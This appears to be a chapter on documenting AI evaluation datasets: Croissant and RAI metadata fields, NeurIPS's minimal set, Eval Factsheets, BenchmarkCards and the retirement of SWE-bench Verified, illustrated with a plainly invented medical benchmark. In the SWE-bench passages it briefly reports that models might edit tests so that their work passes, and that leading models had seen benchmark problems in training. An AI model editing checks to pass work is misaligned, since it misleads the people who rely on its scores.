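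NeurIPS also lists the fields that each part of a dataset needs. A file needs an ID, an address and a format; a record set needs an ID and at least one column; and a column needs an ID, a data type and either a source or a constant value. The two columns of the `splits` record set have neither a source nor a constant value, so they would break the last rule if it were read literally, although they follow MLCommons' own example.

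### Versions, checksums and live datasets

A version number identifies the questions and reference answers used in the original test, which a researcher needs to reproduce a published score. MLCommons recommends three-part numbers, such as 1.0.0, following a software convention. Developers raise the first part for changes that break compatibility, the second for compatible additions and the third for compatible fixes.

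In its discussion of live datasets, MLCommons counts even a bug fix to a data file as an incompatible change. A team that corrected 20 reference answers should therefore probably move its dataset from version 1.0.0 to 2.0.0. If the team only rewrote its description of biases, the data would stay the same, and it could record the change in `sdVersion`, a separate field for versions of the metadata.

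A checksum is calculated from the file itself, so it changes when the file does, even if nobody remembers to update the version number. SHA-256 turns a file's contents into a string of 64 digits and letters. Changing a single character in `questions.csv` produces a completely different string, and it is practically impossible to find two different files with the same one. A researcher can run the calculation on a downloaded copy and compare the result with the `sha256` line. If they match, the copy is identical to the file that the team described. A mismatch could mean a damaged download, the wrong file or an unannounced edit. The difference may not affect the score, since saving the same table with different line endings also changes the checksum.

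Each checksum in a Croissant file has to match the file it describes. *Croissant Baker* (Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that calculates a checksum for each file exactly as it is on disk, including compressed files, so an archive and the table inside it have different checksums. When the researchers uploaded seven open datasets to Hugging Face and Kaggle, the Croissant files that the platforms generated had placeholder links or a checksum for a whole archive instead of one for each file. The researchers were promoting an alternative to those platforms' tools, but the problem is easy to check for. Hugging Face and OpenML also convert most datasets to another file format, according to Akhtar and colleagues, and a converted copy has a different checksum from the original.

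Some of the specification's examples are poor models because their `sha256` values have only 32 characters, half the correct length. Version numbers and checksums are optional, although MLCommons strongly recommends checksums for datasets with versions. A Croissant file can therefore be valid without enough information to confirm that two people tested a chatbot on the same data.

A live dataset is one that keeps changing by design, such as a table of share prices with new rows every day. Its creators set `isLiveDataset` to true. MLCommons advises them to leave out the checksum of any file they still expect to update, because it would soon be wrong. It also advises them not to change the version number for routine additions, so the version number alone does not identify the data behind a score. MLCommons suggests filtering records by date instead, which works only if the records have dates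 and the original tester reported a cut-off date.

The invented benchmark has a fixed set of questions, so it is not a live dataset. If the team wanted to add questions every month to limit contamination, it could put each month's questions in a new file and never edit the old files. Each file could then keep its checksum, and a researcher could report which months a score covers.

### Where the Responsible AI fields come from

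The core fields contain little about how people collected or labelled the data. The RAI extension covers this. MLCommons (2024) published version 1.0 of the core format on 1 March, and the extension appeared five days later.

Jain and colleagues describe how the Responsible AI fields were chosen. The developers began with situations in which someone would need the information, such as assessing fairness or complying with regulations. They then compared eight existing ways of describing datasets, including Data Cards, the Dataset Nutrition Label, CrowdWorkSheets, Hugging Face's dataset cards, Kaggle's metadata and Croissant itself. Datasheets had influenced several of the eight but were not among them. The developers wrote questions that the new vocabulary should be able to answer, added whatever core Croissant lacked, and tested the result on sample datasets.

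According to MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024), Hugging Face's documentation inspired the fields for social impact, biases and limitations, and the data collection field corresponds to one in Kaggle's. Version 1.0 has 20 properties, and the table omits their shared prefix, `rai:`.

| Purpose | Properties |
|---|---|
| The data life cycle | `dataCollection` (how people collected the data), `dataCollectionType` (surveys, web scraping and so on), `dataCollectionRawData` (original sources), `dataCollectionTimeframe` (dates), `dataCollectionMissingData` (gaps), `dataPreprocessingProtocol` (cleaning and filtering) |
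| Labelling | `dataAnnotationProtocol` (tasks and methods), `dataAnnotationPlatform` (tool or platform), `dataAnnotationAnalysis` (disagreement, and how ratings became final labels), `annotationsPerItem` (labels per record), `annotatorDemographics` (who the annotators were), `machineAnnotationTools` (software that added labels) |
| Safety and fairness | `dataUseCases` (recommended uses), `dataLimitations` (known limits and unsuitable uses), `dataBiases` (known biases), `dataSocialImpact` (effects on society) |
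| Compliance | `personalSensitiveInformation` (sensitive attributes), `dataImputationProtocol` (how people filled in missing values), `dataManipulationProtocol` (other changes), `dataReleaseMaintenancePlan` (updates and maintainers) |

Of the 20 properties, 19 take text and one, `dataCollectionTimeframe`, takes a date. MLCommons recommends a list of 16 values for `dataCollectionType` but does not forbid others. A datasheet covers consent, ethics review and annotators' pay, but no property is specifically for any of these. There is also no property for a scoring rule.

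### The minimal RAI set

NeurIPS requires eight fields, which Vanschoren and colleagues drew up with the team responsible for the RAI extension. The fields come from three places.

| Field | Content | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| `rai:dataLimitations` | Known limits and uses to avoid | RAI specification 1.0 |
| `rai:dataBiases` | Known or suspected biases | RAI specification 1.0 |
| `rai:personalSensitiveInformation` | Personal or sensitive information, such as age or health | RAI specification 1.0 |
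| `rai:dataUseCases` | What the data should measure, and the evidence that it does | RAI specification 1.0, with a new emphasis |
| `rai:dataSocialImpact` | Benefits, risks and steps to reduce harm | RAI specification 1.0 |
| `rai:hasSyntheticData` | Whether any of the data is synthetic | NeurIPS hosting guidelines |
| `prov:wasDerivedFrom` | Source datasets | PROV-O |
| `prov:wasGeneratedBy` | How people or software collected, prepared and labelled the data | PROV-O |

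PROV-O is a general provenance vocabulary from W3C, the web standards organisation. Croissant 1.1 recommends it, but the context block in the specification's appendix has no entry for `prov:`, so authors have to add one. A file with RAI fields should also name the RAI specification under `conformsTo`, alongside the core specification.

`rai:hasSyntheticData` has the prefix that MLCommons uses for its RAI fields, but it is absent from both the RAI specification 1.0 and the core specification 1.1. In December 2025, JoanGi (2025), a contributor to Croissant on GitHub, linked to version 1.1 of the RAI specification in a draft, and a reviewer pointed out that no such version existed yet. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz et al., 2026) still listed the same 20 RAI fields in October 2026, without `rai:hasSyntheticData`. The definition available to authors is therefore the one in NeurIPS's hosting guidelines,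 where the field is a boolean (true or false). MLCommons may well adopt the field later, since its RAI team helped to choose the minimal set. Until then, software written for RAI 1.0 may ignore it.

A true-or-false value is easy to search but conveys little. In its *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, an online form for adding the eight fields, NeurIPS tells authors to answer yes if a dataset contains any synthetic content. The invented team, with 150 edited drafts among its 1,200 questions, would give the same answer as a team whose language model wrote everything. NeurIPS therefore encourages authors to describe the process in other fields.

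The minimal set also omits `rai:annotatorDemographics`, the most obvious field for recording that all four Spanish-language raters trained in Spain. The team could put this under biases or provenance, but it would help to fill in the dedicated field too, because someone comparing several datasets would look there first.

### What free text costs

Akhtar and colleagues tested how consistently people fill in Croissant fields. Nine volunteers described ten well-known datasets, including the image collection CIFAR-10 and the question set MMLU, with three volunteers per dataset. For each of the 30 descriptions, they filled in ten core fields and six RAI fields from public sources, such as the dataset's Hugging Face page and paper.

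Akhtar and colleagues measured agreement with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on how many four-word sequences two texts share. Core fields averaged 0.55 and RAI fields 0.41. The core information was easier to find, often on the dataset's page, whereas the RAI information could require a close reading of the paper. Several RAI fields also called for free text, which varies more than a language or an address.

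Agreement on the dates of data collection, an RAI field, averaged 0.63, higher than for most core fields. The publisher, a core field that volunteers often confused with the creator, had the lowest average, 0.26. The three descriptions of personal or sensitive information matched perfectly for three datasets and scored zero for four others.

BLEU is a crude measure for this purpose because it gives low scores to answers that express the same fact in different words. For one dataset, agreement on the licence was low because a volunteer had pasted in the licence's full text instead of its name. The volunteers all came from Croissant's developer community, and none had created the datasets they described. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge these limits. Creators would know more about their data, but people new to Croissant might agree even less about what belongs in each field.

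A later experiment suggests that wording is only part of the problem. For *CroissantMiner*, 22 people checked whether a language model had correctly extracted metadata from 102 dataset papers, with at least three people judging each entry. They did not have to write anything, so differences in phrasing could not lower their agreement. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they reached 0.96 on whether a dataset was live but only 0.45 on the analysis of annotations and 0.46 on preprocessing. They also agreed well about fields that papers rarely covered, because the information was clearly missing. Agreement was again lowest for the publisher field, at −0.09, because some people took it to mean the hosting platform and others the conference or the creators' employer. Arda and colleagues attribute this to the field's vague definition rather than to careless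 annotators.

Free text also makes datasets harder to compare because an entry may be unrelated to its dataset. In the RAI specification, for example, the sample entry on biases for ROOTS, a huge collection of multilingual text, is an exact copy of the entry for DICES, a set of chatbot conversations that people rated for safety. The copied entry describes ratings that ROOTS does not have, but a check for missing fields would accept it.

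Even simple facts can be hard to search for. `rai:annotationsPerItem` is for the number of human labels per record, but its type is text, and the sample entry for DICES is a sentence with three numbers. A program searching for datasets with at least three ratings per record would have to work out which number to use. Property names also vary. The RAI specification has `rai:dataCollectionMissingData`, while the MLCommons documentation for Croissant's Python library has `rai:dataCollectionMissing`, so a search for one will miss the other.

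Akhtar and colleagues planned to replace some free text with more formal values in later versions. The invented team can already do part of this by entering "3" under `rai:annotationsPerItem`, and it can explain under `rai:dataAnnotationProtocol` that three clinicians rated each reference answer.

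## Stating what the dataset should and should not be used for

Creators can describe a dataset's uses in the datasheet, `rai:dataUseCases` and `rai:dataLimitations`. The three overlap, and NeurIPS redefined `rai:dataUseCases` in 2026, so creators can easily put a warning where users won't look for it.

### Where to put an unsuitable use

| Place | Suitable uses | Unsuitable or untested uses |
|---|---|---|
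| Datasheet, section on uses | Tasks that people have already used the dataset for, and others it could serve | Tasks it should not serve, and anything about how it was made that could cause harm in later uses |
| `rai:dataUseCases`, MLCommons 2024 | Recommended uses and guidelines | None |
| `rai:dataUseCases`, NeurIPS 2026 | Uses with evidence of validity | Uses without such evidence |
| `rai:dataLimitations`, both | None | Known limits, and uses the creators advise against |

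The invented medical benchmark might work for voice assistants, but the team has not tried it, so they should list this in `rai:dataUseCases` as a use without evidence. Certifying a hospital chatbot based on its benchmark score would be a mistake, so the team should warn against it in `rai:dataLimitations` and in the datasheet. A use that is both untested and dangerous is worth including in both RAI fields, because some users will read only one.

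MLCommons does not always follow its own definitions in its examples. Its sample entry for DICES, the set of rated chatbot conversations, has no `rai:dataLimitations` field. The entry puts the dataset's main limitation, a small number of demographic categories, under `rai:dataBiases`, so a program that collects limitations would miss it.

Datasheets can have similar gaps. In its datasheet, *VLRS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about satellite and aerial images, answers "N/A" to the question about unsuitable tasks and recommends the test data for training specialised models. NeurIPS warns in its metadata editor that people routinely misuse evaluation benchmarks in this way. *VisualOverload* (2025), a set of questions about crowded images, encourages users to apply the dataset to other tasks "as desired". *AMPLIFAI* (2026), a benchmark of liver scans, gives a more useful answer, saying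 that nobody should use the dataset to diagnose patients and that the US Food and Drug Administration has not reviewed it for clinical use. However, it answers only "No" to the question of whether anything about the data could affect future uses.

### From a list of uses to construct validity

MLCommons originally defined `rai:dataUseCases` as a list of recommended uses, with suggested values such as training, testing and fine-tuning. Its sample entry for a set of satellite images of burnt land lists only "training, validation, testing and fine-tuning". Most labelled datasets can be used for all four, and a user can't tell from the entry what a score would mean.

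NeurIPS kept the field's name for 2026 but now uses the field for a statement of construct validity. Authors name the real-world concept the data should measure and give evidence that the data measures it reliably. They then list the uses for which they have and have not established validity. This fits the track's new emphasis on the claims a dataset can support. NeurIPS warns that a paper may be out of scope if it presents data without explaining the problem, the evaluation and the limits on interpreting the results.

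The guidance in the NeurIPS editor lists expert checks of the reference answers, human baselines, independent audits, and published results from several models as kinds of evidence. Published results are the weakest of these because they can show that a benchmark separates models, but not that it separates them by the ability it is supposed to measure. For each validated use, authors also give the metric and the conditions. They should state whether the evidence covers only some groups, places or kinds of input.

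For synthetic data, authors also need to report how closely it resembles real data, and whether models trained or evaluated on it perform about as well as models that used real data. The invented team would therefore have to compare its 150 model-drafted questions with human-written ones.

This evidence goes beyond what a datasheet normally contains. Because the field kept its old name, a file from 2024 and one from 2026 can hold different kinds of information under it. A validity argument can also be too long for a metadata field. NeurIPS lets authors refer to the paper for material that does not fit, such as equations, but it treats the Croissant file as the long-term record, so the file should include a summary of the evidence.

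### What a score can support

Before collecting evidence, the team has to decide what claim it wants a score to support. For the invented benchmark, a modest claim would be that chatbot A gave safe answers to more of the 1,100 test questions than chatbot B did under the same conditions, but users will be tempted to draw broader conclusions.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The reference answers represent safe advice | Expert checks, with rater agreement for each language |
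| A chatbot is as safe as a doctor on these questions | A human baseline from doctors who answer the same questions under the same conditions |
| A chatbot is equally safe in all three languages | Results by language, and evidence that the questions are equally difficult |
| A chatbot gives safe advice in Mexico | Checks by clinicians who practise there |
| A chatbot is ready for clinical use | Studies with patients, which a set of written questions cannot replace |

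Rater agreement measures whether clinicians judge an answer the same way, but they can agree and still be wrong for a particular user. All the Spanish-language raters might approve 112 as the emergency number, even though the user lives in a country with a different one. A human baseline helps readers interpret a chatbot's score. A score of 85% is worrying if doctors score 98%, but less so if they score 86% because some questions are ambiguous. The doctors should not be the original raters, who have already seen the answers.

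An average can also hide a serious weakness. A chatbot that gave safe answers to 95% of the English and Spanish questions but only 65% of the Swahili ones would score about 85% overall. Google Research's *The Data Cards Playbook*, a guide to dataset documentation, treats results that aren't broken down by relevant group as a gap.

The most direct check is to compare scores with what people care about. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, did this for programming in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It recruited four maintainers, who decide which changes a software project accepts, to review AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified. METR concluded that many were not good enough to accept. The maintainers worked on only three of the benchmark's 12 projects, covering 95 of its 500 problems, but the study is still a reason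 not to treat a pass as proof of usable code. The medical equivalent would be for clinicians to read whole conversations between patients and chatbots and see whether the chatbots with higher scores gave safer advice.

### The entries for the invented benchmark

Both fields accept several values, so the team can write each point as a separate item. The evidence below is invented, like the benchmark.

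```json
"rai:dataUseCases": [
  "Concept: whether a chatbot's reply to one written medical question is safe.",
  "Validated use: comparing chatbots on the 1,100 test questions, with separate scores for English, Spanish (Spain) and Swahili. Metric: percentage of safe replies.",
  "Evidence (October 2026): three clinicians rated each reference answer. All three considered it safe for 372 of 400 questions in English, 366 in Spanish and 342 in Swahili. Doctors who were not raters answered 50 test questions per language. They gave 47 safe answers in English, 46 in Spanish and 44 in Swahili.",
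  "Not validated: whole conversations, spoken questions, other languages, Spanish-speaking countries other than Spain, and predicting harm to patients."
],
"rai:dataLimitations": [
  "We chose the questions ourselves, so they do not show how often patients ask about each topic.",
  "All four Spanish-language raters trained in Spain. Some advice, such as emergency numbers, may be wrong elsewhere.",
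  "Not recommended: deciding whether a chatbot is ready for clinical use. The benchmark does not test whether a chatbot asks for missing information, or what happens to patients who follow its advice.",
  "Not recommended: training or fine-tuning. A model that has seen the test questions can score well without giving safer advice."
]
```

These figures help a user judge how far to trust each part of the benchmark. For 120 questions, at least one clinician objected to the reference answer. Of those questions, 58 are in Swahili, so a low Swahili score may partly reflect disputed answers. The human baseline is too small to show whether the Swahili questions are harder, since the difference between 44 and 47 safe answers out of 50 could easily be due to chance.

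Each "not recommended" item includes a reason. NeurIPS suggests a blunter sentence, "this dataset is strictly not recommended for clinical deployment or commercial applications". This is clear but doesn't give the reason, which could be the quality of the data, a missing test or the licence. The entries are only advice, whereas a licence or terms of use can be legally binding.

### What dataset documentation leaves out

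Two laboratories could test the same chatbot on the invented benchmark and still report different scores. The metric is the percentage of safe replies, but the entries leave out who decides whether a reply is safe, what prompt to use, whether the chatbot may search the web, and how many times to ask each question. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so a score from a single run depends partly on chance.

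Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* shows that much of an evaluation lies outside the dataset. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks on many models, describes its prompt, the tools it gives the model, the problems it includes, its limits on the amount of text, and the computing environment. It uses 484 of the 500 problems because the other 16 do not run reliably on its systems. It also tells models in the prompt not to edit the tests. Otherwise, a model might rename part of the program, change the tests to match, and then fail because the original tests use the old name.

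In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the computing environment, the text limits and the software around the models. Scores on the same benchmark rose significantly. A dataset's version number and checksum would not show these changes.

### Eval Factsheets and BenchmarkCards

Two formats cover the evaluation as well as the data. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) has 27 questions, some mandatory and some optional, in five sections: basic information, what the evaluation measures, how its creators structured it, how it works, and its quality and reliability. *BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) is a template with 30 fields in six groups: benchmark details, purpose and users, data, methodology, targeted risks, and ethical and legal considerations.

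| Information | Eval Factsheets | BenchmarkCards |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and settings | Step-by-step protocol | Optional, under methodology |
| Scoring | Type of judge (people, software or a language model) and protocol | Metrics, calculation and interpretation |
| Model access | Outputs only, partial access to the model's internals, or full access | No field |
| Repeated runs | Under robustness measures | No field |
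| Evidence of validity | Validation and baselines | Validation and baseline results |
| Unsuitable uses | Under known limitations | Out-of-scope uses |

Bordes and colleagues at Meta filled in factsheets for three well-known benchmarks, including MT-Bench, which has 80 conversational questions and uses GPT-4 as a judge. According to its factsheet, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences 80% of the time, and the researchers swapped the order of the two replies to control for position bias. The factsheet for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, records that prompt format changes performance by 10%. In it, they also advise against using the benchmark to judge production code, because the tests do not cover style, documentation or security.

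A datasheet would not normally include such details, and they affect how readers interpret a score. But Bordes and colleagues completed all three factsheets themselves and did not test whether other people could complete them or whether the factsheets helped readers choose better benchmarks.

Sokol and colleagues tested BenchmarkCards by having GPT-4o mini draft 100 cards from published papers and then interviewing ten people with experience of evaluating models, six of them PhD students. Each person saw an example card. Most thought such cards would help them choose and understand benchmarks, and more than half independently asked for sample questions and comparisons with similar benchmarks. The interviews covered only opinions, so it is unknown whether anyone would have made a better choice with a card.

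The researchers also asked benchmark authors to check the drafts. Of the 25 who replied, ten reported that everything was correct or needed only minor clarification. Sokol and colleagues interpret the replies as largely confirming the cards' accuracy, which seems generous when ten is less than half. Authors corrected dataset sizes and descriptions of methods, and pointed out risks that did not apply. The result is better evidence about automatic drafting than about the template. *Auto-BenchmarkCard* (Hofmann, Vejsbjerg and colleagues, 2025) describes a later tool that adds a step to check drafts for factual accuracy.

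A dedicated field can also be filled with an irrelevant answer. Sokol and colleagues define out-of-scope uses as applications or interpretations that misrepresent the benchmark. Their sample entry for BBQ, a test of social bias, is "Deploying models without addressing biases". This is sensible advice about models, but it does not identify any conclusion a BBQ score cannot support. A better entry might be that a low bias score in US English does not show that a model is fair in other languages or cultures.

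An Eval Factsheet would suit the invented benchmark better because its scores depend heavily on who judges the replies. A BenchmarkCard would be more useful to someone choosing among several medical benchmarks. Either could include a recommended prompt and number of runs, but users may not follow them, so they also need to document their own tests. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) provides a machine-readable format for this, with one record for the whole run and another for each question's result.

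In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined published results for 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric. In 96.5% of them, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the maximum reply length or the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. A benchmark's creators cannot supply these settings in their documentation, because only the person who ran the test knows them.

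### When a stated use expires

SWE-bench Verified had unusually strong evidence behind it when OpenAI released it in August 2024. Its problems came from real issues in open-source projects, and automatic tests checked whether a model's solution worked. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI selected 500 of them. Developers widely adopted the benchmark to measure progress in programming.

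On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that the benchmark no longer served this purpose for the strongest models. At least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests were so narrow that they rejected correct solutions. For instance, one set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description did not mention, so a correct solution that didn't use that name would fail. In 26 others, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

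The 59.4% applies only to the difficult problems that OpenAI audited. But the 82 flawed problems are still about 16% of the whole benchmark, well above the 5% to 10% error rate that Epoch AI had previously estimated. If models could solve these problems only with inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%. The best reported score was already 80.9%, which left little room to measure further progress.

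OpenAI was also concerned because every leading model it tested had seen some of the problems in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the description did not state explicitly, and the model's written reasoning showed that it knew about the parameter from the software's release notes.

The flawed tests had been in the benchmark since 2024. They mattered less when models also failed many of the sound problems, but as models improved, the flawed problems probably made up a growing share of the remaining failures. The evidence from 2024 was therefore not enough to support the same use in 2026, even though the data had not changed. The benchmark may still be useful for comparing weaker models, since OpenAI's objection concerns leading models at their current level. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still describes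 its procedure for running it.

Existing documents offer few places to record this kind of change. The datasheet question about obsolescence concerns older versions that the creators no longer support, but SWE-bench Verified became outdated without a new version. `rai:dataReleaseMaintenancePlan` can include a policy for retiring a dataset, but it is not in the minimal RAI set. Reuel and colleagues created a field for whether a benchmark is maintained, deprecated or superseded, and found it empty for all 635 benchmarks in their collection. The field is new and voluntary, and software does not fill it in automatically, so the empty entries are not evidence that creators refuse to retire their benchmarks.

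The invented team can prepare by dating its evidence, as in the entry above, and by deciding in advance when to review it. It could sensibly do so when a chatbot scores above 90%, the share of reference answers that all three clinicians considered safe. Above that score, a chatbot's remaining errors might reflect disputed reference answers more than unsafe advice. If the team then withdrew the validated use, it would update the datasheet and the metadata version.

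### Uses that creators cannot foresee

Any list of unsuitable uses is incomplete, because creators cannot predict everything people will do with a dataset. A long list may mislead users into thinking that anything missing from it is acceptable. Creators can instead state only the uses they have tested. This requires no prediction, and anyone with another use in mind knows they have to find their own evidence.

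The disadvantage of listing only tested uses is that a strict statement could discourage others that would work well. Validation takes a lot of work, so a small team may have tested only one use. The invented benchmark could, for example, be a good source of questions for a linguist studying how medical advice changes in translation. Gebru and colleagues make room for such ideas by asking what other tasks a dataset could serve. A list of tested uses also doesn't include warnings about obvious mistakes. Someone choosing a chatbot for a hospital could reasonably think that the listed use "comparing chatbots" describes what they are doing.

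Still, the case for stating only tested uses is stronger for evaluation data than for training data. A developer who trains a model on unsuitable data may discover the problem when testing the model, but if the test is unsuitable, the score is misleading and the developer may have no later check that would expose it. The invented team should therefore recommend only what it has tested, label other ideas as untested, and warn about the few serious mistakes it can foresee, such as treating a high score as clearance for clinical use.

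The team can also learn about new uses after release. Another datasheet question is whether there is a repository of papers that use the dataset. If one of those papers gives good evidence for a use the team had listed as untested, the team can move that use to the validated ones and cite the paper.

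## Recording biases, personal information and social effects

Three fields in the minimal RAI set cover ethical matters: `rai:dataBiases`, `rai:personalSensitiveInformation` and `rai:dataSocialImpact`. MLCommons defined each in one line, while NeurIPS explains in much more detail what authors should write.

| Field | MLCommons 2024 | NeurIPS 2026 | Related datasheet questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rai:dataBiases` | Biases, if applicable | Known or suspected biases, groups with too much or too little data, and the likely effects | Subgroups and their shares of the data; anything that could lead to unfair treatment |
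| `rai:personalSensitiveInformation` | Sensitive attributes, such as gender or age | Also health, politics and religion; ethics review; privacy measures and the remaining risk | Whether anyone can identify individuals; sensitive data; ethics review; notice, consent and withdrawal of consent |
| `rai:dataSocialImpact` | Social impact, if applicable | Benefits, risks and steps to reduce harm | Effects on the people in the data; possible harms and what users could do about them |

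### Biases

NeurIPS explains in its metadata editor that a biased dataset reflects only part of the world, which does not necessarily make it wrong. Authors should identify that part. NeurIPS gives "the dataset may contain demographic bias" as an example of what not to write. A better entry would state that most annotators came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, that most had higher education, and that these backgrounds affected their judgements of quality. If an imbalance is deliberate, authors should explain why. If a language model generated some of the data, they should describe the model's known biases, because the model can pass them on or amplify them.

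For the invented benchmark, a vague entry would be "The dataset may contain some cultural or geographic bias." That is true of almost any dataset. A specific version could be:

```json
"rai:dataBiases": [
  "All four Spanish-language raters trained in Spain. They may have approved advice that is wrong in Latin America, for example on emergency numbers, brands of medicine or routine vaccines. A chatbot that answers correctly for Mexico may lose points on these questions. We have not counted how many questions this affects.",
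  "Each language has 400 questions by design. An average over all 1,200 gives English and Swahili equal weight, although far more people use English.",
  "A language model drafted 150 questions. It may have favoured illnesses and treatments common in the United States. We edited the drafts but did not check for this."
]
```

The entry about the raters explains how the bias affects scores. For example, newborns in Mexico routinely receive a vaccine against tuberculosis, but most newborns in Spain do not. The Spanish raters could approve a reference answer that tells parents the vaccine is unnecessary. A chatbot that gave the right advice for Mexico would then lose a point, so the benchmark could favour less safe chatbots on questions about Latin American practice.

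The team has already mentioned the raters' training under `rai:dataLimitations`, but repeating it in the bias entry is useful. Users learn from the limitation where not to rely on the scores, and from the bias entry why the scores could be wrong and in which direction.

### Personal and sensitive information

NeurIPS wants authors to name every kind of sensitive information in the dataset, even if they collected it by accident, or state that there is none. They should also report whether an ethics board reviewed the work and what it decided, how they protected people's privacy, and what risk remains. People who write freely about themselves may disclose personal details even if the dataset omits their names.

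NeurIPS's list of categories omits ethnic origin, sexual orientation, genetic data and criminal history. Gebru and colleagues name all four in their datasheet question on sensitive data, so checking both lists is safest. The datasheet is also the better place for details about consent because it has its own questions on the subject.

"The dataset contains no personal information" would be a vague entry for the invented benchmark, and possibly a false one. The team may have been thinking only of names and addresses. A more specific entry, with invented details, could be:

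```json
"rai:personalSensitiveInformation": [
  "Health, age and gender: many questions describe a patient. We made up the patients in the 750 new questions. We do not know whether any of the 300 adapted questions describe real people. We removed names and exact dates from those 300, but someone might still recognise an unusual case.",
  "Raters: we publish where each language group trained, but no names, ages or employers. The ratings have no rater IDs.",
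  "Ethics review: a university ethics board approved the study in March 2026. The raters agreed in writing to the publication of their ratings and of where their group trained. They could withdraw until the release."
]
```

The admission about the 300 adapted questions is more useful than a confident denial because it lets a hospital with strict privacy rules leave those questions out or ask the source dataset's creators where the questions came from.

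### Social effects

`rai:dataSocialImpact` covers more than the datasheet question about effects on the people in the data. A patient in Nairobi who follows a chatbot's advice is not in the invented benchmark's data, but could still be harmed if a hospital chose that chatbot because of its benchmark score.

NeurIPS advises authors to start with who would benefit and what the dataset makes possible. They should then consider the risks of misuse, excessive trust in scores, and harm to communities that the data leaves out or misrepresents. For safety-critical subjects, they should also consider how a failure could harm people and whether the release could encourage premature use. Finally, they should describe what they have done to reduce the risks, such as restricting access or publishing the dataset's limitations.

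Two of MLCommons' own sample entries differ greatly in quality. The entry for ROOTS, the multilingual text collection, has more than 150 words about values, governance and discussions but names no effect on anyone, and it states that its source lists no specific impacts. The entry for The Stack, a collection of computer code for training models, is shorter and more informative. It lists two risks: programmers may rely too much on generated code, and the market for their jobs may change.

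For the invented benchmark, "This dataset will make medical AI safer and benefit society" would be vague. MLCommons allows several values for the other two fields but only one for this, so the specific version is a single text:

```json
"rai:dataSocialImpact": "Benefit: developers can find unsafe advice in Swahili and Spanish as well as English. Main risk: a hospital could treat a high score as proof that a chatbot is safe for patients, and a wrong answer could delay emergency care. Spanish speakers in Latin America face an added risk because no clinician who trained there checked the answers. Mitigation: we recommend separate scores for each language and warn against using a score as clearance for clinical use. These steps only help if users read and follow them."
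```

The last sentence is unflattering, but it shows readers that nothing technical prevents the misuse.

### Annotation fields

Label bias is hard to detect unless users know who labeled the data and how much the annotators disagreed. Three more RAI fields can hold this information, though none is in the minimal set. The entries below are invented examples.

```json
"rai:annotatorDemographics": [
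  "12 clinicians, four per language. All four Spanish-language raters trained in Spain.",
  "Across all 12: seven women and five men, each with at least five years of experience."
],
"rai:annotationsPerItem": "3",
"rai:dataAnnotationAnalysis": "All three raters approved the reference answer for 1,080 of the 1,200 questions. We kept the other 120 and publish the number of approvals for every question. We cannot tell whether clinicians from other countries would agree."
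```

Jain and colleagues consider annotators' demographics, instructions and devices crucial for judging label quality. The number of ratings also matters, because users can't see any disagreement if each question has only one. With three, they can see that two clinicians approved an answer and one objected, but not why. Creators can use `rai:dataAnnotationAnalysis` to report whether different groups of annotators disagreed systematically.

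The fields are most informative when read together. All three raters approved 366 of the 400 Spanish answers, compared with 342 of the Swahili ones. The demographic entry suggests that the raters of the Spanish answers may have agreed more often because they trained in the same country and learned the same guidelines. The higher figure therefore may not mean that the Spanish answers were more reliable, particularly for patients in Mexico.

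NeurIPS puts much of the information about annotation under `prov:wasGeneratedBy`. Authors use this field to describe the annotators' instructions, quality checks and agreement scores, as well as where the annotators live, what languages they know, and how the team recruited and paid them.

### What DICES-350 tells a user

DICES-350 is a set of 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into giving an unsafe or undesirable reply. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe recruiting 123 people in the US to rate every conversation on 16 safety criteria, then excluding 19 whose work seemed careless, for example because they had answered suspiciously fast. Most such datasets have only three to five raters per conversation. The table summarises MLCommons' sample entries for the dataset.

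| Field | Sample entry, in short | Missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| `rai:annotatorDemographics` | 104 raters: 57 women and 47 men; 49 Gen Z, 28 millennial and 27 Gen X or older; 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial | All the raters were in the US |
| `rai:annotationsPerItem` | 104 ratings per conversation, on 16 criteria | Whether the downloaded file also includes the 19 excluded raters |
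| `rai:dataAnnotationAnalysis` | Why 19 raters were excluded; experts also rated every conversation | How often experts and other raters disagreed |
| `rai:dataBiases` | Few demographic categories | Which categories apply to this dataset |
| `rai:personalSensitiveInformation` | No entry | The data includes each rater's gender, ethnicity and age group |
| `rai:dataSocialImpact` | No entry | Any benefits or risks |

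The demographic entry is the most useful. Users can see from its numbers that nearly half the raters belonged to Gen Z, although MLCommons introduces the dataset as demographically balanced. Someone studying what older people consider unsafe would have only 27 raters to go by, the youngest of them in their forties.

The bias entry is confusing because it refers to four demographic categories but lists three, and mentions two locations although all the raters were in one country. Aroyo and colleagues were describing DICES-350 together with its larger companion, DICES-990, which had raters in the US and India. The entry is apparently a shortened version of their text that doesn't separate the two datasets. A user could wrongly conclude that DICES-350 includes views from outside the US.

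The most important omission is how much the experts and the other raters disagreed. Aroyo and colleagues found that the expert label differed from the majority label in 34% of conversations. In 30%, the experts considered the conversation unsafe and the majority considered it safe, and in 4% the reverse was true. A program that matched the experts every time would therefore score 66% against the majority. Anyone who uses DICES-350 as a test needs to know which set of labels a score is based on. The disagreement would fit well under `rai:dataAnnotationAnalysis`.

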